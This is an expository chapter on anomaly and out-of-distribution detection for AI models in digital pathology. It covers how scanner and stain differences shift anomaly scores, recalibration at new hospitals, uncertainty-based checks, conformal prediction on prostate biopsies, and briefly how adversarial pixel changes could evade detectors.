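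The false-alarm rate in a hospital remains uncertain, because only four of the slides were clean. One of them, the breast slide with a lot of fat, accounts for much of the improvement, and another is the frozen section. Repeating the training shows that the result does not depend on a lucky run, but it adds no new patients or tissues. As with the four stomach melanomas in Berlin, even a perfect result on four slides would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 53%.

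The diffusion detector's image generator was trained on TCGA, so it may rebuild these slides better than slides from a hospital outside its training data. The study also has nine lung slides but only one to three from each of the other organs, too few to show which normal tissues a pool for another organ would lack. A laboratory that builds a detector for skin or prostate would have to check this by running it on clean slides of that organ and looking at what it flags.

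## Slides from other hospitals, scanners and stains

A laboratory can build a normal pool from its own slides, check it on clean tissue, and still get many false alarms when it replaces its scanner or opens a new batch of dye. The change alters the images, and therefore the anomaly scores, even though the tissue and the correct diagnosis stay the same. The same can happen when a hospital adopts a detector that another hospital developed.

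### How the same tissue gets a different score

To isolate the effect of a scanner, researchers scan the same glass slide on several machines. *SCORPION* (2025) does this with 48 slides and five scanners. It provides ten aligned regions from each slide, with five images of the same tissue for every region. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung specimens and six scanners. Any difference between the embeddings of the same region comes from the scanner, not the patient.

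The light passing through a tissue section falls exponentially with the amount of dye in its path, which depends on both the staining and the section's thickness. If a section 3 micrometres thick lets through half the light, one 5 micrometres thick with the same concentration of dye lets through 0.5^(5/3), or 31%. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists section thickness among the causes of failure at new hospitals, along with fixation, staining and scanners. Its effect is harder to isolate than a scanner's, because a lab can't cut the same tissue again at a different thickness.

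These changes affect reconstruction errors directly. Suppose a new scanner increases the contrast of every patch by 20%, and the model still rebuilds the same proportion of the pattern. The squared error rises by 44%, because 1.2² is 1.44. If the scanner instead reduces contrast by 20%, the error falls by 36%, and an abnormal patch may no longer reach the threshold.

In an embedding, the simplest model of a new scanner is a constant shift δ that it adds to every patch. For familiar patches, the average squared Mahalanobis distance then rises from d, the number of values in the embedding, to

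d + δᵀS⁻¹δ.

With 768 uncorrelated, normally distributed values, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 768, and a threshold of about 834 flags 5% of familiar patches. If a new scanner moves each value by 0.3 of its standard deviation, the average rises to 837, and about half of the familiar patches exceed that threshold. A shift that small would be hard to notice in any single value. A normal pool from one scanner makes the problem worse. It varies little in the directions in which a new scanner moves the embeddings, and the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions with little variation.

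### One threshold at four hospitals

Suppose a detector at hospital A gives familiar slides an average score of 0.30 and anomalous slides an average of 0.45. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.382 wrongly flags 5% of familiar slides. Three other hospitals use the same detector and threshold, but their scanners shift every score by a constant amount. All the numbers are invented.

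| Hospital | Shift in scores | False alarms | Missed anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 5% | 9% | 0.98 |
| B | +0.05 | 26% | 1% | 0.98 |
| C | +0.10 | 64% | Under 0.1% | 0.98 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.4% | 36% | 0.98 |

Hospital C would notice the problem on the first day, but Hospital D probably would not, because its detector raises hardly any alarms and misses more than a third of the anomalies.

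A constant shift does not change the order of the slides, so the AUROC is the same everywhere. A good AUROC at a second hospital, such as the Berlin stomach detector's in Munich, is therefore no evidence that the original threshold would work there.

In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report that this happened to a diagnostic model they trained on BRACS, a public collection of 547 breast slides. They fixed a threshold for triage, and 48–53% of benign slides in BRACS passed, depending on which of four foundation models supplied the embeddings. Only 0–7% passed at a second hospital, and 22% passed in HISTAI, a public collection from which they used 517 cases. Yet the AUROC for sorting slides into benign, atypical and malignant was 0.82–0.86 at the second hospital, close to the 0.86–0.88 in BRACS.

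Hernandez and colleagues attribute the change to image acquisition, which moved the scores of benign slides closer to those of lesions. Their model compares a score with a fixed threshold, as an anomaly detector does, but it is not an anomaly detector.

### An early test of the model's own confidence

In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* (2020), Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues tested whether a diagnostic model's uncertainty could warn of unfamiliar slides. They trained networks to find breast cancer in lymph nodes, using 372 slides from six sites. They then tested them on breast cancer from a new hospital, colon cancer in lymph nodes, and squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck, a type of cancer not in the training data.

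Researchers compared an ordinary network with three alternatives. The first averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. The second runs one network 50 times with random parts switched off. The third, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels.

| Method | Accuracy, breast, known hospitals | Accuracy, breast, new hospital | Accuracy, colon | AUROC for detecting squamous carcinoma |
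|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.5% | 94.3% | 79.0% | 0.641 |
| Five networks | 90.1% | 94.3% | 78.1% | 0.732 |
| Random parts off | 91.0% | 93.8% | 78.0% | 0.598 |
| Mixup | 86.5% | 93.4% | 75.8% | 0.863 |

Accuracy did not fall at the new hospital, perhaps because the training slides already came from six sites. Changing the organ did much more harm, and the networks also became overconfident. The ordinary network's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.1 percentage points at the new hospital and 11.8 on colon cancer.

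None of the methods reliably identified squamous carcinoma as unfamiliar. If unfamiliar patches counted as the positives, as the precision-recall figures imply, catching 95% of them would mean wrongly flagging 47.5% of familiar patches with mixup, and almost all of them with the other methods. The networks still classified 87.5–89.7% of patches on the squamous slides correctly as tumour or normal, so a laboratory that only wanted to find tumour would have got mostly correct answers. Thagaard and colleagues concluded that users could rely on the uncertainty estimates within the organ and disease used for training, but should not expect a warning about new abnormalities.

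### Testing new classes and changed images separately

Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) argued in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* that earlier studies had mixed up two tasks. A detector should flag every image of a new class, they said, but when only the image conditions have changed, it should flag only those the diagnostic model gets wrong.

For the first task, they used patches of eight types of breast tumour and nine types of bowel tissue. They left two breast types or three bowel types out of training, treated those as the new classes, and repeated this until every type had been left out. They ran each version ten times with different random seeds and measured the AUROC.

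For the second task, they digitally altered familiar patches by adding blur, colour changes, artefacts and scanning defects. They then measured how well each detector separated the model's mistakes from its correct answers on the altered patches. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rather than AUROC, because AUROC is sensitive to the diagnostic model's accuracy, which makes comparisons between models unfair.

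To calculate it, imagine sending patches to a pathologist in order of their scores, highest first, and plotting the share of errors that remain. If A is the area under this curve, then

PRR = (A_random − A_detector) / (A_random − A_perfect).

A random order gives 0, and an order that puts every mistake first gives 100%.

The table shows results for one network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled tissue patches. ViM measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data and combines this with the network's raw diagnostic scores.

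| Detector | New breast types, AUROC | New bowel types, AUROC | Altered breast patches, PRR | Altered bowel patches, PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.864 | 0.886 | 36.6% | 53.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.834 | 0.875 | 33.4% | 51.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.754 | 0.870 | 33.7% | 60.7% |
| Probability of the leading diagnosis | 0.794 | 0.809 | 34.1% | 61.7% |
| Uncertainty of four networks | 0.839 | 0.844 | 37.4% | 62.6% |

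ViM was best at finding new classes, and the uncertainty of four networks was best at finding mistakes on altered images. Oh and colleagues saw the same tendency across their experiments, but no detector was best in all of them. With a different network, pretrained on biomedical images and captions, ViM's AUROC for new bowel types fell to 0.834, slightly below the 0.840 for the probability of the leading diagnosis.

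A likely explanation is that embeddings keep details that the diagnostic model does not need but that can reveal a new class. Whether an altered image leads to a wrong answer depends more on how close the final scores are. A laboratory could therefore check both the embeddings and the final scores. Oh and colleagues found that combining ViM with the probability of the leading diagnosis worked about as well as using four networks, with much less computation.

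On altered breast patches, even the best detector would catch mistakes only a little over a third as well as a perfect one. This weakness is serious because the alterations reduced the single network's accuracy on those patches from 96.6% to 57.3%. The experiments are also a limited guide to hospital practice, because they use artificial changes instead of real scanners and separate patches instead of whole slides. PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a threshold that had stopped working.

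### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Hospitals leave a combination of traces on their slides. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues measured these traces in 20 foundation models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025; journal version June 2026), using patches of 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. According to Health Capital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, a simple classifier could identify a patch's hospital from its embedding with 88–98% accuracy.

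That figure alone does not show that distances are unreliable, because a classifier can detect a small but consistent difference. The robustness index is more relevant to a detector that uses distance. In its original form, from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), it compares how many of each patch's 50 nearest neighbours share its cancer type with how many share its medical centre. An index above 1 means that more neighbours share the cancer type. Of the ten models in that study, only Virchow2 scored above 1.

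Kömen and colleagues use a revised index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. In one foundation model, Phikon-v2, lymph-node patches grouped first by hospital and only then by whether they contained tumour. In Virchow2, the order was reversed. Kömen and colleagues also found a diagnostic model that confidently called a malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

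A distance-based detector can rank healthy tissue from a new hospital as more abnormal than a rare disease from its home hospital. Suppose differences in tissue and differences between hospitals lie at right angles in the embedding space. If a patch differs from its nearest normal neighbour by b in tissue and h in hospital traces, its distance is √(b² + h²). A patch of the rare disease from the home hospital with b = 2 and h = 0 then scores 2, while a healthy patch from a new hospital with b = 1 and h = 2 scores about 2.24.

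Differences between hospitals' slides can also inflate an anomaly detector's published results. This may have happened when Kahya and colleagues took lung cancers from one collection and benign lung conditions from another, since the detector could have separated the slides by their source instead of by disease. A fair test needs both familiar and unfamiliar slides from each hospital.

### Comparing a whole batch with the training data

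Pathologists cannot easily see a small shift in one slide's embedding, and a detector may not flag it, but the same shift is easy to measure across many slides. For example, the average of one embedding value over 100 independent slides has a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation. If a scanner shifts that value by half a standard deviation, the shift is five times the standard error.

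Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, use this principle to estimate whether a diagnostic model will do worse at a new hospital. Their Fréchet domain distance needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. It works in four steps:

1. The diagnostic model processes every slide in both collections and gives each patch an attention score, which determines how much the patch contributes to the diagnosis.
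2. For each slide, the software keeps the 64 patches with the highest attention and averages their embeddings.
3. For each collection, it calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix C of these averages.
4. It compares the two collections using

FDD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

Tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If each slide were described by a single number, the formula would reduce to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. The distance therefore grows when the average slide changes or when slides become more or less varied.

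The researchers trained ten versions of a model on 770 lymph-node slides from the Camelyon collection. They compared the collection's 629 test slides with 302 slides from a hospital in another country, and with four overlapping subsets of those 302 slides. For each version, they calculated how closely the distance tracked the drop in performance.

| Measure | Average correlation with the drop in performance |
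|---|---|
| Fréchet domain distance, 64 patches | 0.70 |
| Same formula, average of all patches | 0.49 |
| Representation shift, 64 patches | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty of five networks | 0.45 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.29 |

The patches with the highest attention gave a better warning than the average of all patches, probably because changes in tissue that the model ignores do little harm. Changes in the model's confidence were a poor warning.

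A correlation of 0.70 is encouraging but uncertain, since each correlation appears to rest on only five comparisons and the subsets share slides. The distance also does not show whether a change is harmful. The model did better on ductal carcinoma from the new hospital than on test slides from its original hospital, although the two sets of slides differed. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

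A laboratory also needs batches of similar size, because small ones differ more by chance. For two random samples from the same hospital, the expected value of ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × Tr(C). Against a reference of 629 slides, that value is almost eight times larger for a batch of 20 than for a batch of 200. A laboratory could draw many home batches of the same size as the new one and check whether the new batch's distance is unusual compared with theirs.

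Batch comparison cannot replace a detector for single slides. If one slide in 100 shows a rare disease, it shifts the batch average by only a hundredth of that slide's difference from normal, so the distance would barely change.

### Making the images or embeddings more alike

*Stain normalisation* recolours each slide to match a reference. A common method estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains, then rescales the amounts. Normalisation can't restore detail that a scanner failed to capture, and it can hide a fault from the laboratory. If a failing stain bath leaves a slide with 40% of the usual haematoxylin, the software multiplies the measured amount by 2.5. The detector then treats the slide as properly stained, but faint nuclei may still be missing and the image noise is stronger. Methods that model only two dyes also handle pigment and ink badly.

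Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the embeddings, which considerably reduced errors at other hospitals but did not eliminate them.

*Colour augmentation*, or random colour changes during training, helped the Berlin detectors in Munich but probably made them less sensitive to brown pigment. Other changes involve the same trade-off. If developers blur training patches to prepare for a scanner with softer images, the detector learns to treat blurred tissue as normal and will miss slides that are out of focus. Developers should therefore base the range of changes on measurements of real slides. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to simulate measured differences in staining. A laboratory could use it to check, before a new stain arrives, how much its detector's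 scores would change.

Using a more robust foundation model requires no change to the images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three collections and found similar rankings on each, so a model that is robust on one set of hospitals will probably do comparatively well on others. Developers can also retrain an existing model to make it less sensitive to differences in scanner and stain. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) did this with ten models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, with no observed loss of performance.

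*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also improved robustness in every model it tested. On TCGA slides, however, a patch's nearest neighbours were slightly less likely to share its class after the fine-tuning, again for every model. The harm could be greater for an anomaly detector than for a diagnostic model, because training that removes the difference between scanners that produce sharp and soft images may also remove the difference between a sharp slide and a blurred one. Neither study's robustness index would show that loss.

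*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) corrects a foundation model's embeddings without changing the model. The software learns from pairs of scans how a scanner shifts embeddings, then uses other regions of the same slide to estimate the shift for each new region. On the SCORPION slides, this reduced the average distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16.3–38.5%, so most of the difference remained. The method also adds a risk for anomaly detection. If a defect covers the whole slide, the regions used for comparison would have it too, and the software might treat it as part of the scanner's effect.

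### Recalibrating on local slides

The most direct remedy is to keep the same detector and set a new threshold using familiar slides from the new hospital. In the example above, raising hospital C's threshold from 0.382 to 0.482 would bring false alarms back to 5% and missed anomalies back to 9%.

That works perfectly only because the scanner shifted every score by the same amount. If it had also doubled the standard deviation to 0.10, the threshold for 5% false alarms would be 0.564, and the detector would miss 56% of anomalous slides. Recalibration controls false alarms but can't restore the separation between familiar and anomalous slides. To measure that separation, the hospital also needs some local anomalous slides.

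Somebody also has to check the calibration slides. If one in 20 of hospital C's slides were an unrecognised anomaly, the 95th percentile would rise to about 0.513, and the detector would miss 23% of anomalies instead of 9%. A fault in every calibration slide is worse. For example, if the scanner is slightly out of focus throughout the collection period, that blur will count as normal under the new threshold.

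A hospital could also add its own slides to the normal pool, or subtract the difference between the two hospitals' average embeddings. Adding slides gives the detector examples of local colour and texture. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that a small number of stain-varied slides in the training set made diagnostic models more robust, so the detector may not need many. Subtracting the difference takes less work but assumes that both hospitals see the same mix of patients. If inflammation is much more common at the new hospital, part of the difference comes from disease, and subtracting it would make inflamed tissue look more normal.

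A new scanner, a new stain supplier or a change in slice thickness may each require recalibrating the detector. With 200 local slides per calibration, the true false-alarm rate would still vary by a few percentage points between calibrations, as calculated earlier.

The hospital should test the diagnostic model on local slides with confirmed diagnoses before recalibrating the detector. A high alarm rate after a scanner change may correctly signal that the model no longer works well. In that case, raising the detector's threshold would stop the alarms without correcting the model's mistakes.

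## Missed disease and wrong diagnoses on familiar-looking slides

An anomaly score measures how unusual a slide looks, but a diagnostic model can misdiagnose a familiar-looking slide and correctly diagnose an unfamiliar one. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory processes 1,000 slides, 40 of them unfamiliar. Its detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar slides and 5% of the familiar ones, whether or not the AI diagnosis is right.

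| Slide and AI diagnosis | Slides | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 940 | 47 | 893 |
| Familiar, wrong | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Unfamiliar, right | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, wrong | 30 | 27 | 3 |

The detector flags 28 of the 50 wrong diagnoses. It lets through the other 22, including 19 of the 20 on familiar slides. A perfect anomaly detector would let through all 20. Most studies would count the one wrong diagnosis it flags on a familiar slide as a false alarm, although the flag is useful.

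Real models also make mistakes on familiar slides. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran a prostate cancer model on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*). The model missed cancer in 10 biopsies and reported it in 4 benign ones.

Correct diagnoses on unfamiliar slides are common too. Dolezal and colleagues tested their lung model on 700 squamous cell carcinomas from the cervix, oesophagus, and head and neck. An ordinary version of the model named the cell type correctly in 98.6% of them. The version with an uncertainty cutoff marked 238 as low-confidence, but the ordinary version had named at least 228 of those correctly.

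Oh and colleagues object to an earlier test for a similar reason. The test counted bowel tissue in a prostate biopsy as something to flag, but the two organs are next to each other and the extra tissue does not necessarily change the diagnosis. They think a detector should flag such a biopsy only if the diagnostic model misdiagnoses it.

### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors relying on a classifier trained only on familiar classes have this problem by design. A distance score measures whether an image's features lie far from those in the training data. An uncertainty score measures whether several of the familiar classes fit the image about equally well. Neither score measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

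Training a classifier rewards only features that separate the listed classes from one another. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Similarly, a lung model could represent a gland-forming tumour from another organ with the same features as a lung adenocarcinoma.

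The researchers trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the error a better score could remove. Even with this information, which a real detector never has, the classifier could not fully separate the two in the harder image sets. Some of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made the detector worse on others, so a developer could not choose them in advance.

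Uncertainty scores also fail, but differently. They can be high for a familiar photograph that contains several objects, because it fits several classes. Uncertainty separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models also label many unfamiliar images confidently. Across 14 models, uncertainty scores missed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

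A likelihood model learns the distribution of familiar images directly, but Li and colleagues argue that this is still not enough to detect unfamiliar ones. The optimal test compares an image's likelihood under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and the model supplies only the familiar one. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct familiar distribution gives −2 the same low density as 2, although unfamiliar values are almost never near −2. Scoring values by this density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A score that rises with the value reaches 0.921, but using it requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values lie.

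### Replies to the argument

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more varied images learn more features, and that this helps, but slowly. When they tested the largest version of DINOv2 on unfamiliar photographs similar to the familiar ones, there was still a gap of more than 5 AUROC points that no distance or uncertainty score could close.

Another approach is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". One test used keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the sets of new classes. However, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under changed image conditions, because the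 training had taught the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of images.

A hospital can avoid that loss of accuracy because the Berlin detector is a separate network, and training it on outliers leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The detector comes close to doing this, using tissue from other organs to represent the unknown distribution. The weakness that Li and colleagues found with hamsters and mice still applies, since the detector did worst on colon diseases that look more like ordinary colon than like another organ.

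Detectors that use a foundation model's embeddings directly also avoid part of the criticism, because the foundation model wasn't trained only to separate a hospital's listed diagnoses. Kahya and colleagues' results fit this: a detector using two example slides in TITAN's embedding space identified unfamiliar slides better than standard scores calculated after a lung classifier.

The argument is therefore strongest against using a narrow diagnostic model to check itself, and weaker against anomaly detection in general, which, as Li and colleagues note, does not require a change in distribution. For example, a melanoma in the stomach can turn up among the same laboratory's ordinary biopsies when the distribution has not changed. Even a perfect test for whether a slide comes from a different distribution would not establish whether the laboratory can trust the diagnosis.

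### Why disease that looks almost normal is hardest to find

A disease that changes the tissue only slightly has little effect on the anomaly score. If scores for familiar slides follow a normal distribution, and the disease raises the average score without changing the spread, the number of cases the detector misses depends on how much the scores for diseased and familiar slides overlap.

| Rise in average score, in standard deviations | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
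|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% |

Because the two distributions have the same shape, the last column also gives the false-alarm rate a laboratory would have to accept to miss only 5% of cases. Reducing the overlap between the distributions requires a score that responds more strongly to the disease, since changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms.

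The sign of disease may also be much smaller than a patch. A fringe of bacteria 3 micrometres thick along one side of a 512 × 512 pixel patch at 20× magnification covers about 1.2% of the patch. If the reconstruction error in the fringe is ten times the error elsewhere, the patch's average rises by only 11%, which normal variation could easily hide. Scoring smaller areas makes the fringe more prominent, but it produces more scores and so more chances of a false alarm.

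In other diseases, each small area looks normal and only the arrangement of the tissue is abnormal. Glands in a healthy colon stand side by side like test tubes in a rack, and long-standing inflammation can make them branch or space them unevenly. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* notes that even pathologists can hardly detect such changes in single patches of the size its detector used. A larger patch would show more of the arrangement but less cell detail, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, so a detector probably needs both small and large patches.

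Sometimes the H&E slide does not contain enough evidence. According to Dippel and colleagues, collagenous colitis, lymphocytic colitis (an excess of immune cells in the colon's surface layer) and spirochaetosis require special stains. If H&E does not show a sign, no score calculated from the image can detect it.

These diseases have a large effect on the Berlin detector's results. Pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis together account for fewer than 10 of the 100 anomalous slides. The researchers removed them and recalculated the share of colon cases that the detector could clear.

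| Sensitivity for anomalies | Colon cases cleared, all anomalies | Colon cases cleared, without the two diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The researchers argue that the exclusion is justified because pseudomelanosis is harmless and pathologists usually need a special stain to find spirochaetosis. But they excluded the diseases after seeing that the detector missed them, which would make any detector look better. A laboratory that relied on the higher figures would also need another way to find spirochaetosis.

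Dippel and colleagues suggest addressing this with semi-supervised learning, which would add a few labelled anomalies to the training data. This could improve detection of anomalies the system is known to miss, but it would help less with subtle diseases for which nobody has collected examples.

### Using the diagnostic model's own uncertainty

Before anomaly detectors were built on foundation models, researchers often tried to use the diagnostic model's own uncertainty to flag unreliable diagnoses. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) describes the aim as referring potentially wrong predictions to a pathologist. In principle, one uncertainty score could catch both unfamiliar slides and mistakes on familiar ones.

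In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens trained networks to tell normal lymph-node tissue from breast cancer metastases. They then measured the networks' uncertainty on lymph nodes containing lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that belonged to neither class.

Their network has several output branches, called heads, which share the earlier layers. A special loss function makes the heads specialise during training, so their predictions should differ more on unfamiliar tissue. The network needs only one pass per image, whereas an ensemble has to run several separately trained networks. Their conference talk, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology* (2020), gives these results:

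| Method | AUROC for lymphoma | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.842 | 0.775–0.913 |
| Ten networks | 0.868 | 0.799–0.929 |
| Random parts off | 0.883 | 0.815–0.941 |
| Ten heads | 0.917 | 0.863–0.965 |

The intervals overlap a lot, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Thagaard and colleagues' similar networks did much worse on squamous cell carcinoma, with an AUROC of 0.732 for an ensemble of five. This is probably because squamous carcinoma looks enough like a breast metastasis to be confidently labelled "tumour", while lymphoma fits neither class well. If so, a good result on one unseen cancer is weak evidence that a method will detect another.

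Dolezal and colleagues' uncertainty cutoff was better at finding mistakes than at finding unfamiliar tumours. In an outside collection of lung cancers, the ordinary model gave the right diagnosis for 85.3% of patients. The version with the cutoff was right for 97.5% of the patients it diagnosed confidently. But it also confidently called 21.5% of other tumours lung cancer, when none of its listed diagnoses could be right.

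Uncertainty estimates also gave no benefit when one class was rare in the training data. With ten times as many slides of one lung cancer as of the other, the confident predictions were no better than those of an ordinary model. This matters because the rarer of two diagnoses is often the more dangerous one.

In theory, unfamiliar images are best detected using only the uncertainty caused by too little training data, not the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image. An ensemble measures the first kind by how much its members disagree. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as familiar training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar images are as common as before. In one of Oh and colleagues' experiments, the disagreement between four networks detected new breast tumour types with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.839 for their total uncertainty. For new bowel tissue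 types, the figures were 0.786 and 0.844.

### Conformal prediction on prostate biopsies

Olsson and colleagues turned their prostate model's uncertainty into a rule for when to ask a pathologist. Their method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible diagnoses. It compares each new biopsy with calibration biopsies of known diagnosis, much as the conformal threshold for slides does, but with a separate comparison for each label:

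1. The model gives the biopsy a probability of cancer and a probability of benign tissue.
2. For each label, the software calculates the share of calibration biopsies with that label that fit it even less well. This share is the label's p-value.
3. It keeps every label with a p-value above the tolerated error rate, which was 0.1% for cancer detection.

If one label remains, the laboratory can accept it. If both remain, a pathologist has to decide. The researchers interpret an empty set, where neither label fits, as a sign that the biopsy is very different from the training data.

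Researchers tested the method on the 794 ordinary biopsies and on 179 with rare patterns that had few or no examples in the model's training data. The rare patterns included benign conditions that look like cancer, such as adenosis, a crowding of small glands.

| Result | Ordinary biopsies | Benign imitators of cancer | Unusual cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 108 | 71 |
| Errors, model alone | 14 | 34 | 10 |
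| Errors, conformal prediction | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sent to a pathologist | 175 | 106 | 37 |

Conformal prediction removed most errors in every group. It referred 80% of the rare patterns to a pathologist, compared with 22% of the ordinary biopsies, so the model's uncertainty was higher for unusual tissue. Many of the referrals were unnecessary, since the model alone was right about 74 of the 108 benign imitators, but few routine biopsies show these patterns.

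The software never returned an empty set, which would mean rejecting both labels, even for the rare patterns. This follows from how it scores biopsies. Suppose the lowest probability it gave the correct label was 20% among the benign calibration biopsies and 10% among the cancers. To reject both labels for a new biopsy, it would have to give benign less than 20% and cancer less than 10%, but the two must add up to 100%. The rule can therefore refer only biopsies with intermediate probabilities. A strange biopsy will pass if the software labels it confidently, and three of the rare ones passed this way with the wrong diagnosis.

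The calibration set, with 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, was also too small for a 0.1% error rate. With p-values calculated as described, the software rejects "benign" only when a biopsy fits that label less well than all 471. This would happen by chance to one in 472 new benign biopsies (0.21%), and the same error would affect one in 367 new biopsies with cancer (0.27%). One error in 794 biopsies is compatible with both these rates and the stated 0.1%.

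Like an anomaly threshold, the guarantee fails on a new scanner. Olsson and colleagues tested it on 449 biopsies scanned on two machines, and the error rates exceeded their targets only when the scanner differed from the one used for training. They estimated that a statistical test could detect the change of scanner with 49 biopsies, or with 10 or 12 if the laboratory had changed too. The biopsies from the new laboratories also had a different proportion of cancers, which may have made the change easier to detect.

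The software can be uncertain about a cancer's grade even on familiar slides. At 80% confidence, it returned more than one grade for 43% of 354 cancers from the home laboratory. Experts also disagree about grades. On another set of 87 biopsies, the grades the software returned included 83% of the individual votes of 23 specialists. A high uncertainty score on such a biopsy reflects a difficult grading decision and is not a sign of rare disease.

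### What a combined check gains

The two kinds of score tend to catch different problems, so a laboratory can flag a slide if either is high. In the example of 1,000 slides, suppose an uncertainty check flags 5% of the familiar slides with a right diagnosis and 60% of all the others, and that its flags are independent of the anomaly detector's within each group. These rates are again invented.

| Slide and AI diagnosis | Slides | Flagged by the anomaly detector | Flagged by either check |
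|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 940 | 47 | 92 |
| Familiar, wrong | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar, right | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar, wrong | 30 | 27 | 29 |

The combination flags 41 of the 50 wrong diagnoses instead of 28, but it also flags about 45 more correct ones. If the laboratory instead lowered the anomaly threshold enough to add the same number of false alarms, it would catch at most 32 wrong diagnoses, because nearly all the errors on familiar slides would still go unflagged.

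The gain is smaller if both checks flag the same slides, and how often they do varies between experiments. Oh and colleagues had good results from combining the two. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis distance to the probability of the leading class. This improved results for some models on pictures of textures, but showed no clear advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar images.

Adding the scores also means that a very confident diagnosis can cancel out a large distance. Separate thresholds avoid this and show the pathologist whether the slide looked unusual or the diagnosis was uncertain. Another option is to include the distance in the conformal method. Olsson and colleagues note that the conformal score can use information about the input as well as the predicted probability, which would allow empty sets for unusual biopsies.

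In the example, 8 familiar slides with a wrong diagnosis still pass both checks. They look ordinary and the model diagnoses them confidently, so only a better diagnostic model or a pathologist's review would find them.

### Deliberate changes to an image

Somebody could also alter an image on purpose. Calculated changes to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, can change the output of image-recognition networks, including those used in pathology. A patch of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so the effects of many small changes can add up.

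An anomaly detector may not detect such a change. If every value moves by one brightness level out of 255 and the changes are unrelated to the existing reconstruction error, the mean squared error rises by about 0.000015, compared with the error of 0.004 for the normal patch in the earlier example. A detector that uses embeddings might react more strongly, because the change has to affect the diagnostic model's features to alter its diagnosis. But someone who knew how the detector worked could also try to keep its score low.

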